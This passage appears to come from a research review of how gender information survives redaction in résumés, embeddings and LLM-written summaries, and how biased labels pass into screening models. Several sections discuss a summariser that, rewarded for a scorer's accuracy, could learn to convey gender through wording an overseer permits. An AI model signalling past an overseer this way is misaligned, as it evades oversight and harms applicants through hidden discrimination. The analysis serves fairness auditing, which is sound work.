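| 40,000 | 0.54 |

To measure how removing gender information affected screening, Parasurama and Sedoc trained another BigBird model to predict callbacks from the résumé and the main details of the job, and tested it on the same stripped résumés. Its performance held until roughly 10,000 deletions had lowered the gender AUC to about 0.7, and then began to fall. By the time gender had almost disappeared, the screening model was useless. They conclude that nobody can hide gender completely from a screening algorithm without a significant loss of performance.

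The AUC of 0.54 shows that one classifier could no longer recognise gender, but the text may still have contained it. BigBird had learned from nearly complete résumés, and Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain it after deleting thousands of different words. Some of its failure may therefore come from the unfamiliar form of the text. A new classifier trained on the stripped résumés might have learned to use words that BigBird had made little use of.

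Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, show how large this effect can be. They replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in a large collection of photographs with a constant value. A model trained on the original photographs was right 76.7% of the time on clean images and 0.5% of the time on the damaged ones. A model trained from scratch on damaged photographs was right 63.5% of the time. Neighbouring pixels repeat each other far more than neighbouring words do, so the gap for résumés is probably smaller, but nobody can infer its size from this experiment.

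Recommendation letters offer a closer comparison. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied 8,992 letters for applicants to a US medical residency programme. They changed every explicitly male word to its female equivalent, removed the remaining words that best predicted gender, such as "emotional" and "humanitarian", and retrained their classifiers. Accuracy fell by at most 5.5% and F1, averaged over the two genders, by at most 2.7%. They report that gender remained more predictable than chance. The averaged F1 is the better measure here because 69% of the letters were for men, so always guessing "male" would have been at least as accurate as the best classifier before the last removal, which reached 68%.

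A drawback of retraining is that the new model can learn from the pattern of deletions instead of from what is left, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes. If women's résumés lost more words than men's, for example, a new classifier could infer gender by counting the gaps. This would make it harder for a researcher to tell what the remaining words reveal. It would be a more serious problem for an employer, because a model scoring the résumés could also use the gaps to infer gender.

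### What the loss of screening performance means

The screening model was also not retrained on the résumés with words removed. Retraining might have improved its callback predictions, so the measured loss in performance may be too large as well. Performance began to fall at a gender AUC of about 0.7, but that threshold may not apply to other models or other text.

Other methods may offer a better trade-off than deleting words between hiding gender and keeping useful information. General-purpose debiasing did little to hide gender. When Parasurama and Sedoc used word embeddings from which other researchers had removed a gender component, the AUC for predicting gender fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. Adversarial training, which rewards a model for doing its task while keeping a second model from recovering gender from its representation of the text, looks more promising. In *Closing the Gender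 Wage Gap* (2022), embeddings of 900,000 anonymised résumés predicted gender with an AUC of 0.94. After adversarial training, a model could still identify the applicant's industry with an accuracy of 0.89, and the salary gap between jobs recommended to men and to women was no longer statistically significant. But a person's industry is probably easier to predict than a recruiter's decision.

Parasurama describes a later project with Sedoc that tried feature removal and adversarial training on hiring outcomes. According to the preliminary results, these methods can eliminate bias with little loss of accuracy. This is compatible with the earlier conclusion about hiding gender, because a screening model can stop using gender even if the résumé still reveals it.

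The screening model learned to predict real callbacks, and nobody knows how biased those were. If they were fair, performance fell because the deletions removed useful information about the candidates. If recruiters favoured men, performance may have fallen partly because the model became less able to imitate that bias. This happened in the worked example, where the scorer without gender agreed with the recruiter less often but judged candidates better. The callback data can't separate these explanations because they contain no independent measure of who would have done the job well.

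*Gendered Language in Resumes*, a study of 330,000 matched résumés, found some evidence that gender affected callbacks at IT firms. It used a model to predict each applicant's gender and measured how far the résumé departed from what was typical for that gender. Women with less typical résumés received fewer callbacks, but men with less typical résumés did not. This does not prove that recruiters penalised the women for their style, because the women may have differed from other applicants in ways the matching missed. If recruiters did penalise them, a scorer could reproduce the penalty only by detecting both that the résumé reads like a man's and that a woman wrote it. A classifier that used only style would tend to mistake these women for men.

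### A baseline for claims of learned hiding

Suppose a summariser writes accurate summaries of such résumés and is not trained further. It will mention a scouting award or a role assisting a manager because those are in the résumé. If a classifier recovers gender from the summaries with an AUC of 0.70, the summaries leak gender even though the summariser has not learned to hide anything.

Showing that a summariser learned to pass on gender requires comparing its summaries with summaries of the same applications written before training, or by a summariser trained in the same way on fair labels. The second comparison is more informative because training can also make summaries longer or more detailed, and longer summaries may leak more about everything. A comparison is needed even after redaction, because a résumé without names or pronouns still has a baseline well above 0.5.

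The summaries from before and after the language model's training must be tested with the same kind of classifier. The same stripped résumés gave an AUC of 0.75 with one classifier and 0.82 with another, so switching to a stronger classifier partway through could show a rise of 0.07 even if the summaries had not changed. Each set of summaries still needs its own newly trained classifier, because one trained only on the old summaries could miss a leak in the new ones if the language model's wording had changed.

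An accidental leak can still earn reward once the scorer adapts. In the worked example, a yes-or-no clue to gender had to be right more than five times in six to improve accuracy. Real résumés give a graded signal, strong for some candidates and weak for others. With v = 0.6, an AUC of 0.82 and the same two bell curves, the signal would be strong enough to make rejection the better guess for about 28% of qualified women and 3% of qualified men. A scorer that rejected them would raise its accuracy from 85% to about 85.6% without any change in the summariser. This assumes the summary preserves the whole signal, and a four-line summary would probably lose much of it.

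A scorer that has not been trained on biased labels may ignore protected attributes it could infer. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine language models 620 artificial résumés that differed only in a section on community work, activities and interests. The models always inferred ethnic or cultural background from this section when the clues were explicit, but when the clues were faint, success ranged from 8.6% to 69% across models. When the models rated the candidates for a job, the common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Chen and Xiao acknowledge that their test could have missed small effects, partly because most models shortlisted everyone. Tan and colleagues, however, found that planted clues changed models' hiring decisions in favour of Chinese and Caucasian men. Neither experiment trained the models to match a recruiter's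 past decisions, so neither measures how much of this information a scorer would learn to use if it were rewarded for doing so.

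## Admissions scores with a known bias added

Isley and colleagues took real applications to a master's programme in public policy, shifted the scores in men's favour by a known amount, and trained models on the result. Knowing the size of the bias makes it possible to measure how much a screening model gains by imitating it. This can't be measured from the IT firms' callback records, because nobody knows how prejudiced those recruiters were.

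Isley and colleagues used 1,112 applications from the 2025–2026 admissions cycle. Each contained a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays. Admissions officers had scored every application on a scale from 4 to 20, and most received between 10 and 17. Isley and colleagues treated these scores as correct. The officers may have had biases of their own, but the scores only need to provide a fixed reference for measuring the effect of the added bias.

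### A bonus for men and a penalty for women

For each applicant, Isley and colleagues drew a random amount Z from a bell curve with mean b and a standard deviation of 1. They then turned the true score Y into a biased label Y′:

- for a man, Y′ = Y + Z
- for a woman, Y′ = Y − Z

The values of b ranged from 0 to 2.5. Men gain b points on average and women lose b, so the labels favour men by an average of 2b. At b = 2.5, a woman with a true score of 16 and a man with a true score of 11 both get a label of 13.5 on average. Individual labels vary, and at b = 1 about one applicant in six draws a negative Z, which lowers a man's label or raises a woman's.

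The models received each applicant as a list of about 1,000 numbers, called a "black-box" embedding because nobody chose what the individual numbers should mean. To make this list, Isley and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to convert each type of document into an embedding, and kept the first 250 numbers of each. They added some structured data but left out gender, since an admissions office probably could not legally give it to a model.

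Isley and colleagues then trained a ridge regression to predict the biased labels from these numbers. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, which helps when there are almost as many inputs as applicants. They predicted each applicant's score with a model that was not trained on that applicant's label. Compared with the screening task, the embedding replaces the summary, the regression replaces the scorer, and there is no overseer.

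### Swapping gender in a whole application

Changing only the name would be a poor swap test here, because a letter of recommendation may use "she" for the applicant many times. Isley and colleagues built on *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), which describes swap tests on applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district. The audit found moderate race and gender disparities in several language models' assessments, largely regardless of which application materials the models were given.

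In the admissions files, a language model marked the applicant's name and every explicit sign of the applicant's gender: pronouns, titles, family words such as "daughter", job names such as "waitress", and memberships of single-sex organisations. It supplied a male and a female alternative for each sign, and a second model looked for any it had missed. Each version also received the name of an earlier applicant of the matching gender from the same home country. Subjects and interests that only correlate with gender, such as nursing or ballet, stayed unchanged.

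If h(x) is the score that a model gives to application x, its bias in the swap test is

bias(h) = average of [h(male version) − h(female version)]

The result is in points on the 4–20 scale. A positive number means the model gives the same application a higher score when it appears to come from a man.

### How the labels' bias reaches the model

Isley and colleagues prove a formula for this bias. Suppose a model predicts the biased label as well as the embedding allows. Let μ be the best prediction of the true score from that embedding, and let π be the probability, given the embedding, that the applicant is a man. The applicant then has a probability π of having gained b points on average and a probability 1 − π of having lost b. The best prediction of the biased label is therefore

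μ + bπ − b(1 − π) = μ − b + 2bπ

To get the swap-test bias, subtract the prediction for the female version from the prediction for the male version. The constant −b cancels, which leaves

bias with biased labels = bias with true labels + 2b × average of [π(male version) − π(female version)]

The last factor is how much the inferred probability of being male shifts when the gender cues change. If the embedding contained no trace of those cues, the shift would be zero and the model would inherit none of the added bias under this test, however large b was. The shift would be 1, and the model would inherit all of the added bias, if the cues fully determined the inferred gender.

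The proof assumes that the added bias depends only on gender, so strong and weak female applicants must lose the same number of points on average. Real prejudice may be more selective. The recruiter in the worked example rejected only qualified women, so a scorer that knew gender would rate qualified men 60 points above qualified women and rate unqualified men and women the same. The average gap of 30 points would be wrong for both qualified and unqualified applicants. Isley and colleagues expect the broader lesson to hold for other forms of bias, but the exact formula would not hold.

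The swapped files must also resemble files that real applicants could have sent, or the inferred probability means little. This is one reason to replace a sorority with a plausible fraternity when the swap changes a woman to a man.

### From a preference for women to a preference for men

Isley and colleagues estimated the shift at 0.912. Changing the gender cues could, for example, raise the inferred probability that an applicant is a man from 4% to about 95%. The model trained on the true scores had a bias of −0.67, so it favoured women by about two-thirds of a point. The formula becomes −0.67 + 1.824b with these two estimates.

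| Average advantage for men, b | Gap added to the labels, 2b | Swap-test bias from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.37 | 0.73 | about 0 |
| 1 | 2 | about +1.15 |
| 2.5 | 5 | about +3.9 |

The biases that Isley and colleagues measured in their trained models almost perfectly matched the formula's predictions. A gap of 3.9 points is very large when most true scores fall within a seven-point range.

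At b = 0.37, the model would pass a swap test even though its labels favoured men by almost three-quarters of a point. The labels' bias towards men would cancel the preference for women that the model had learned from the true scores. So an auditor can't infer from a swap-test result near zero that the labels were fair. The auditor would also have to test a model trained on unbiased labels, and employers rarely have such labels.

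The shift is so large because the embeddings reveal gender almost perfectly. Models that predicted applicants' self-reported gender from the embeddings reached an AUC of 0.996. This is higher than the 0.82 for stripped résumés because the admissions files still contained names, pronouns and everything else that an overseer would forbid.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, found much the same on other text. They tested nine embedding models on FairCVdb, which contains 24,000 applicant profiles that combine real online biographies with invented qualifications. With text-embedding-3-large, the model that Isley and colleagues used, a classifier identified gender correctly for 99.5% of the original profiles. When the biographies were scrubbed of names, pronouns and titles, its accuracy fell to 80.2%.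 The lowest accuracy on the scrubbed text with any of the nine models was 74.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A summary that satisfies the overseer is closer to the scrubbed biographies, so its shift would probably be well below 0.912.

### Who gets a place

Isley and colleagues then imagined that the programme admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores, or about 222 people. As b rose, the share of women among them fell steeply, reaching nearly zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of those admitted also fell, because less qualified men took the places of more qualified women.

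Experiments on FairCVdb measured a similar loss. The dataset has three sets of scores: unbiased, gender-biased with a penalty for women, and ethnicity-biased. In *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) trained scoring models on the unbiased and gender-biased scores, then used each model to draw up a shortlist of 500. They processed the biographies with two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they kept frozen so that only the layers above them learned from the scores.

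| Language model and training scores | Men on the shortlist | Best men found | Best women found | Best candidates found overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unbiased | 48.6% | 76.8% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| BERT, biased | 69.4% | 87.6% | 54.8% | 71.2% |
| RoBERTa, unbiased | 47.8% | 74.0% | 77.2% | 75.2% |
| RoBERTa, biased | 67.0% | 83.6% | 56.0% | 69.8% |

The "best" candidates are those with the highest unbiased scores. When trained on the biased scores, the models found more of the best men, mainly because they shortlisted more men. But they missed so many of the best women that the shortlist as a whole got worse. An employer that measured success by agreement with the biased scores would not notice this loss.

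### A gender gap from fair labels

The preference for women at b = 0 needs another explanation, because Isley and colleagues added no advantage for either gender. The admissions officers might have favoured women, or the model might show omitted variable bias, using gender as a substitute for relevant information that the embedding left out.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that strong grades in quantitative courses are worth 2 points, that 60% of the women and 30% of the men have them, and that the embedding records gender but not these grades. Women then earn an average of 1.2 points from their grades and men earn 0.6, so the model predicts best if it gives every woman 0.6 points more than an otherwise identical man. Its bias in a swap test would be −0.6, even though the officers judged everyone by the same standard. The model would give too much credit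 to women without the grades and too little to men with them.

Isley and colleagues express the general case for linear models:

bias(h) = s₁α₁ + s₂α₂ + … + sₚαₚ

Here sⱼ is the average change in input j when the male version replaces the female version, and αⱼ is the model's weight on that input. In the invented example, a single input, gender, changes by 1 and has a weight of −0.6. If the model also received the grades, they would explain the difference between men and women, and the weight on gender would fall to zero.

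Something like this seems to have happened with the real applications. When Isley and colleagues gave their models richer inputs, including rubric scores for past academic performance that the embeddings captured poorly, the preference for women almost disappeared. They conclude that the officers' decisions were probably not biased. The result is good evidence against a direct preference for women. But it can't rule out that the officers gave too much weight to criteria on which one gender does better, because a swap test leaves those parts of the application unchanged.

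An employer also cannot assume which way a model leans before it learns from the employer's own decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports swap tests on language models from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, 14 for race and 13 for gender. The bias reversed direction across generations of models. Models that favoured names suggesting a Black applicant also tended to favour women's names, while the only one that favoured names suggesting a white applicant also favoured men's. A scorer built on such a model could start training with a preference that partly hides the recruiter's bias or adds to it.

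### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

Isley and colleagues raise the same possibility for Amazon's recruiting tool. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that Amazon began building programs in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, which learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system penalised the word "women's", marked down graduates of two women's colleges, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

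The usual explanation is that the historical data caused the bias, but this can mean at least two different things. In one passage, Mujtaba and Mahapatra attribute the low scores to the small number of women in the training data. In another, they cite Amazon's tool as an example of screening models that reproduce institutional bias because they learn from previous hiring decisions. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an American Civil Liberties Union article, that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data will almost certainly reproduce the existing workforce.

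If the labels were fair and the inputs complete, a shortage of women in the data would make the weight on the word "women's" unreliable but not systematically negative. The shortage would matter more if the models rewarded similarity to past résumés, as Goodman suggests, because anything rare in those résumés would then lower a candidate's score. If the models predicted recruiters' decisions, and recruiters had favoured men, the word would predict rejection even with plenty of women in the data.

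In Isley and colleagues' alternative, "women's" would get a negative weight if men in Amazon's archive more often had some relevant skill that the list of terms failed to capture. This would happen even if every past decision had been fair and there were no shortage of women.

Some of Dastin's details fit this account. The models gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as writing computer code. A term that nearly everyone lists cannot separate good programmers from bad ones, so the models may have had little information about ability and may have relied on less relevant words. But Dastin's sources also said that problems with the data led the system to recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and that its results were almost random. The system could have had both biased labels and poor inputs, but Dastin does not specify what the models learned to predict,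 so his report is not enough to tell.

The two explanations require different fixes. If the system lacked information about ability, better inputs could have removed the penalty for "women's". If its labels were biased, gender would still have helped predict them even with better inputs, so the penalty could have remained. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the programs wouldn't sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. The company eventually disbanded the team. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

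### When training can change the representation

The embedding model stayed fixed in the admissions study, so the regression could learn how much weight to give each number in the embedding but could not change what the numbers recorded about an applicant. The shift of 0.912 was therefore the same at every value of b. The screening task uses a summary instead of an embedding, and training can change the summary.

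The formula helps to show what the summariser and scorer could gain. Let D be the shift in the inferred probability of being male, now measured from the summary. Assume that half the applicants are men, that the swapped files resemble those of real men and women, and that gender adds no information about true quality. When the scorer makes the best use of what the summary reveals about gender, two things follow:

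- its average squared error falls by b²D
- its swap-test bias rises by 2bD

At b = 1, a summary with D = 0.1 lowers the squared error by 0.1 and gives men an advantage of 0.2 points. If training raised D to 0.5, the squared error would fall by another 0.4 and the advantage would grow to 1 point. With a fixed embedding, the scorer can use D but can't change it, whereas rewarding a summariser for the scorer's accuracy also rewards it for increasing D.

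*Bias in Multimodal AI* (2020) reports an early experiment on synthetic résumés that shows this reward. A network trained on gender-biased scores predicted those scores with smaller errors when its inputs contained information about gender.

*Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023), a later study from the same research programme, shows that biased labels can also make gender easier to recover from a network. The researchers trained a network to score candidates from FairCVdb using a face photograph, a biography and a list of qualifications. They trained it once on unbiased scores and once on scores with a penalty for women, using the same inputs. The network was never trained to identify gender, but gender helped it predict the biased scores. The researchers then trained separate classifiers to guess gender from one of the network's inner layers. The best classifier was right 65.0%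 of the time after the network was trained on unbiased scores and 89.5% of the time after it was trained on biased ones.

Peña and colleagues saw a similar change in the layers above their frozen language model. They drew a map that placed candidates close together if an inner layer represented them similarly. Candidates clustered by field of work with unbiased scores, but with biased scores those clusters broke up and most candidates fell into two regions by gender.

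Training can also reduce the amount of information about gender in a model. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), three language models learned to predict people's occupations from biographies. The researchers measured how much each layer helped to compress a list of the people's genders, since a layer with more information about gender allows a shorter description of the list. After training, the layers contained much less of this information, especially the final ones. Gender is apparently less useful for predicting occupations than for predicting scores that have been lowered for women.

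These results make it plausible that a summariser would learn to reveal more about gender, but they come from inner layers. An inner layer can use any pattern of numbers that helps the next layer, and no overseer checks it. A summariser has to write ordinary sentences and can convey gender only through wording that the overseer permits, so the increase in recoverability could be much smaller.

To test a summariser the same way, an investigator would swap the gender cues in the original application, have the model summarise both versions, and compare the scorer's ratings. Swapping words in the finished summary would usually change nothing, because the overseer has already discouraged explicit signs of gender. The test could detect a summariser that mentioned the career break in Keller's file but omitted it from the male version. If the summariser mentioned the break in both, the ratings would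 probably match, even if the scorer had learned to mark down career breaks because the recruiter had rejected so many women who had them.

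## What language models leave in the text they write about a candidate

Several studies have run the first half of that test on ordinary language models. The researchers change the name or gender in a person's file, have a model write about both versions, and compare the texts. They did not train the models on a recruiter's biased decisions or ask them to signal anything, so any trace of gender in the writing appeared without being rewarded.

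Two of these studies seem to disagree. In one, a simple classifier could usually tell whether a German résumé written by ChatGPT or Gemini was for a man or a woman, even after researchers removed names and gendered job titles. In the other, summaries of English résumés hardly differed in tone or readability whether the résumé had a man's or a woman's name.

### Thirty German profiles and forty names

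For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues took 30 real profiles from Chemistree, a German job-matching company. Each profile contains questionnaire answers about skills, experience and preferences, but no name, age, gender or ethnicity. The researchers combined every profile with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. The names came in pairs that shared a surname, such as Marcel Popp and Ramona Popp, and every applicant was 40 years old.

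Each language model was then asked to act as a career coach and write a one-page résumé for every combination, filling in missing information realistically. This gave 1,200 résumés per model. Because only the name varied, any systematic difference between the men's and women's résumés had to come from the model's response to the name.

Next, the researchers edited the profiles roughly as an overseer would demand. They deleted the personal details and any other mention of the name, changed feminine job titles such as *Beraterin* (female consultant) to the basic form *Berater*, and merged pairs such as *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* into a single term. Then they trained a classifier to guess the gender of the name from the remaining words, regardless of their order. They trained it on 24 profiles and tested it on the other six, repeating this 30 times with different splits.

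| Model that wrote the résumés | Gender AUC | Gender accuracy | Ethnicity AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.900 | 82.5% | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.915 | 87.7% | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.754 | 67.0% | 0.503 |

A similar classifier reached an AUC of only 0.75 on the stripped IT résumés, which real men and women had written about their own careers. The comparison is rough because the language and the type of text differ, but surprisingly, résumés based on identical answers revealed more about gender than those based on real people's different careers. One likely reason is that a single model repeats its habits across hundreds of texts, which makes them easier for a classifier to learn than the varied habits of thousands of human writers.

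### *Fachkraft* for women, *Profi* for men

On average, the classifier needed only about five words for GPT-4o-mini, seven for Gemini and eleven for Qwen. For all three models and in all 30 runs, it treated *Fachkraft* as a sign of a woman. The word means "specialist", and German speakers often use it as an inclusive alternative to gendered job titles, so an overseer would have no reason to forbid it. *Profi* ("pro") pointed to a man in Gemini's résumés. In GPT-4o-mini's, the merged term for *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau*, the male and female words for a specialist, pointed to a man.

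Leininger and colleagues conclude that overtly gendered wording was not the main cause of the leak. This is debatable for GPT-4o-mini. The merged term replaced only *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau*, and it appeared mostly in men's résumés. The model probably called men *Fachmann* and women *Fachkraft*, and seldom wrote *Fachfrau*. If so, the merged term still suggested that the candidate was a man.

Replacing all three words with a single word would have closed this gap, but the classifier might then have relied on other words. The researchers chose the simplest classifier that predicted about as well as the best one, so it may have ignored many weaker clues. They did not retrain it without the words it relied on most.

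Qwen's word choices were slightly closer to a stereotype, with *Sport* and *ergebnisorientiert* ("results-oriented") associated with men. But counts of words from established lists of "agentic" language (such as words for ambition) and "communal" language (such as words for warmth) showed no consistent gender difference across the models. The résumés for men and women were also about equally long. An auditor who checked only for familiar stereotypes or shorter résumés would probably have missed that the text revealed the candidate's gender.

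### Summaries with men's and women's names

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to the summariser's in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*. They used 525 artificial résumés and 1,175 from a public collection, all without names. They added first names typical of Black women, Black men, White women and White men to each résumé, always with the surname Williams. For the artificial résumés, they also made versions in which a language model added awards, volunteering and clubs to suit the candidate's race and gender. In one example, Latoya Williams mentors at Black Girls Code and Heather Williams at Girls Who Code.

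Six language models then summarised each résumé in 100 or 200 words and assessed the candidate's suitability for a job. Seshadri and colleagues scored the summaries on five measures:

- reading ease, based on the length of sentences and words
- reading time, which is proportional to the number of characters
- polarity, or how positive the sentiment is
- subjectivity, or how much the text contains opinion instead of fact
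- regard, or how favourably the text presents a demographic group

For each measure, they compared the summaries of the same résumés under two kinds of name, using a paired t-test to check whether the average difference within pairs was larger than chance would explain. The rate of "invariance violations" is the share of tests that found a difference after a correction for the number of tests.

The violation rate for gender was zero or near zero for every model. It was higher for race, averaging 16.76% for Mixtral 8x7B, the most affected model. Only Command-R had no violations for race. Each model was given 80 tests per attribute (five measures × two pairs of groups × eight combinations of settings), so Mixtral's rate corresponds to about 13 tests.

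The rate counts tests instead of candidates and ignores which group came off better. It therefore does not support Seshadri and colleagues' claim that, in the worst case, models could describe roughly 20% of the remaining candidates in less preferable ways. A rate of 20% could come from tiny average differences across all the summaries, some in favour of Black candidates. The rate can also be zero when individual men's summaries differ from the matching women's, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

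To find out whether the five measures capture anything recruiters care about, the researchers asked six HR professionals to choose between paired summaries, 200 pairs in all. The summaries in each pair were made to differ in one respect: whether they gave figures for achievements, whether they covered only work experience, or whether they credited the individual or the team. Four of the six preferred figures and one preferred to leave them out. Three slightly preferred individual credit and one strongly opposed it. For each of the three differences, all five measures also differed significantly between the two kinds of summary.

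This is reasonable evidence that the measures detect some differences that matter to recruiters. But the professionals did not compare summaries that differed only in the candidate's race or gender, and the check can't show that the measures would detect every difference a scorer could use.

### Why equal tone can hide different words

A comparison of averages can miss a difference that a classifier detects easily. Suppose a summariser writes *Fachkraft* in 80% of its summaries of women and *Profi* in the other 20%, and does the reverse for men. A scorer that used this pattern could identify a candidate's gender correctly four times out of five. But the two words have similar meanings, and *Fachkraft* is only four letters longer, so the women's summaries would average only 2.4 characters longer. If two summaries of the same résumé typically differ by about 100 characters for other reasons,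 the average difference over 525 pairs has a standard error of more than 4 characters, so a t-test on reading time would probably not detect the pattern.

The German résumés show that this can happen. They matched in length and stereotyped language but still gave an AUC of about 0.9. Seshadri and colleagues did not train a classifier to guess gender from their summaries, so their near-zero rate does not show how much gender information the summaries contained.

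A measure can also differ significantly between groups yet barely help predict which group a candidate belongs to. With 525 pairs, a t-test can detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, but a classifier that used only that measure would reach an AUC of about 0.53. Mixtral's violations for race therefore don't show that anyone could easily recover a candidate's race from its summaries.

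*Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer model. ChatGPT-5.0 wrote 30 pairs of letters for surgical trainees, with one letter in each pair about "Hannah" and the other about "Eric". The letters had almost the same average length (310 and 305 words) and emotional tone (97.0 and 96.8 on a scale up to 99), but Hannah's contained more auxiliary verbs, personal pronouns and words about communication than Eric's.

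But the evidence for those word differences is weak. Mao and colleagues compared 30 features of the letters, not counting openly gendered words, so one or two would probably differ significantly by chance. When they repeated the experiment with the name "Alex" and changed only the pronouns, the three differences disappeared, but the letters for women now used more "prosocial" words.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) reports a larger test, in which four models summarised male and female versions of 617 care records of older people in London. Google's Gemma used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. It more often began a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", where a man's summary would say that Mr Smith has care needs. As with *Fachkraft*, no overseer would think to forbid the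 word "text".

Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in sentiment, themes or individual words, so this kind of leak is not inevitable. But Rickman tested words one at a time, so a classifier that combined many small differences might still have recovered some information about gender.

Gemma's summaries also differed in content. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's version mentioned only "subsequent health complications". A difference like this could affect a decision even if the reader never thought about gender. A hiring equivalent would be a summary that lists Brandt's SQL and Python but mentions only Keller's "technical skills". Rickman found very few invented diagnoses, so the main problem was that Gemma left out details about women.

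Findings about tone in the care records also depend heavily on the measuring tool. Rickman used two sentiment classifiers, whose scores for the same summaries had a correlation of only 0.09. The two gave opposite results for BART, one of the older models. Rickman excluded a third classifier because it scored records differently when only the gender changed.

### Race and ethnicity

The German classifier did barely better than chance at telling Turkish from German names, whereas Seshadri and colleagues found more differences for race than for gender. The source material may explain part of this contrast. A summary might mention a Black students' association because the résumé did, and the German profiles contained nothing comparable.

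Grammar may also matter, because a model writing in German has to choose between male, female and neutral words for many jobs but has no such choice to make for ethnicity. The few ethnic clues the classifier found were faint and came from content. One was the word *Muttersprache* ("mother tongue"), which appeared in GPT-4o-mini's résumés mostly where the model had listed Turkish as the applicant's native language.

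Ethnicity becomes much easier to recover when the résumé contains cultural details. Tan and colleagues found that stated languages were enough to reveal it. But they removed languages last, and Chen and Xiao object that this order could not show what the other clues would reveal alone. When Chen and Xiao gave every candidate the same language entry, the models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time.

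Both experiments measured what a model can infer from planted clues, not what it adds when writing a text. But Tan and colleagues' basic résumés allow a comparison, because another language model wrote them without reference to a name or any other personal identity. From these résumés, a model guessed gender with an F1 of 0.472, no better than chance. Adding languages made almost no difference, but activities raised the F1 to 0.774, volunteering to 0.861 and hobbies to 0.980. So text written by a language model does not automatically indicate a candidate's gender. In the German experiment, that information came from the name in the prompt.

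### How far the two studies carry over

The German models had more freedom than a summariser, which has to condense an existing file. They turned questionnaire answers into whole careers and could invent missing details. But the strongest clue they left was a choice between near-synonyms, and a summariser makes that kind of choice in every sentence.

A model that can invent details may also reveal gender through them. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) note in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* that US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. Yet when ChatGPT generated nearly 40,000 résumés, it made the women 1.6 years younger on average than the men and gave them less work experience, according to a University of California article by Walsh. Leininger and colleagues gave everyone the same age, so their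 experiment largely excluded this kind of leak. It could affect real screening if applicants used a language model to write their résumés, because the difference would already be in the text the summariser received.

The clue from *Fachkraft* depends on German and may have no close equivalent in English. Gemma's use of "text" suggests that English summaries can contain equally ordinary clues, but that evidence comes from one model's summaries of care records.

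The German study is also small. Its thousands of résumés came from 30 profiles, and each test used only six profiles. The three models' AUCs had standard deviations of 0.034 to 0.046 across splits, so the gap between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini may be noise, but Qwen's lower AUC probably reflects a real difference. The same 40 names appeared in training and testing, so the results show that the patterns in the models' text carry over to new profiles, but not whether they carry over to new names.

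All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and their results give little basis for predicting how newer models behave. Among three sizes of Qwen, the gender AUC was 0.683 for the smallest, 0.754 for the middle one and 0.686 for the largest, while accuracy rose steadily from 63.6% to 68.7%. Changing how the model picks words had about as much effect as changing its size. When the middle model chose each next word or word fragment from the 64 most likely options instead of the top 20, its AUC fell to 0.704, presumably because more varied wording made its patterns less regular.

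Researchers could compare the studies directly by applying the German method to Seshadri and colleagues' summaries. They would remove names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender, then train a classifier to predict gender from the remaining text. An AUC near 0.5 would suggest that the studies' results differ because of the language or the task, while a high AUC would suggest that they differ because of the measures.

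### From a leak to a biased decision

Leininger and colleagues warn that recoverable gender is a precondition for biased decisions but not direct evidence of them. A scorer might rate *Fachkraft* and *Profi* the same.

Measuring whether a scorer uses such differences is hard, because forcing it to choose between candidates can make it appear to discriminate. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés, the ratio of selection rates relative to Anglo candidates was 0.39, less than half of what the four-fifths rule requires. But many choices depended on which résumé came first. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of cases, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

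Tan and colleagues did allow ties, and they also had models score résumés one at a time. In the scoring test, résumés with stereotypically male details ranked about one place out of eight higher than those with stereotypically female details in all four ethnic groups. This is better evidence that models use gender clues, though the clues were much more obvious than a choice between two words for "specialist".

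A swap test also needs a comparison with changes unrelated to gender. In a separate experiment, Seshadri and colleagues used embedding models to rank résumés against job advertisements. When they swapped in a name from another gender or racial group, nearly half of the top five résumés dropped out of the top five. Swapping in a different name from the same group had almost the same effect. With one embedding model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 72.76% of the top five. An auditor who tried only the gender swap could mistake this general instability for gender bias.

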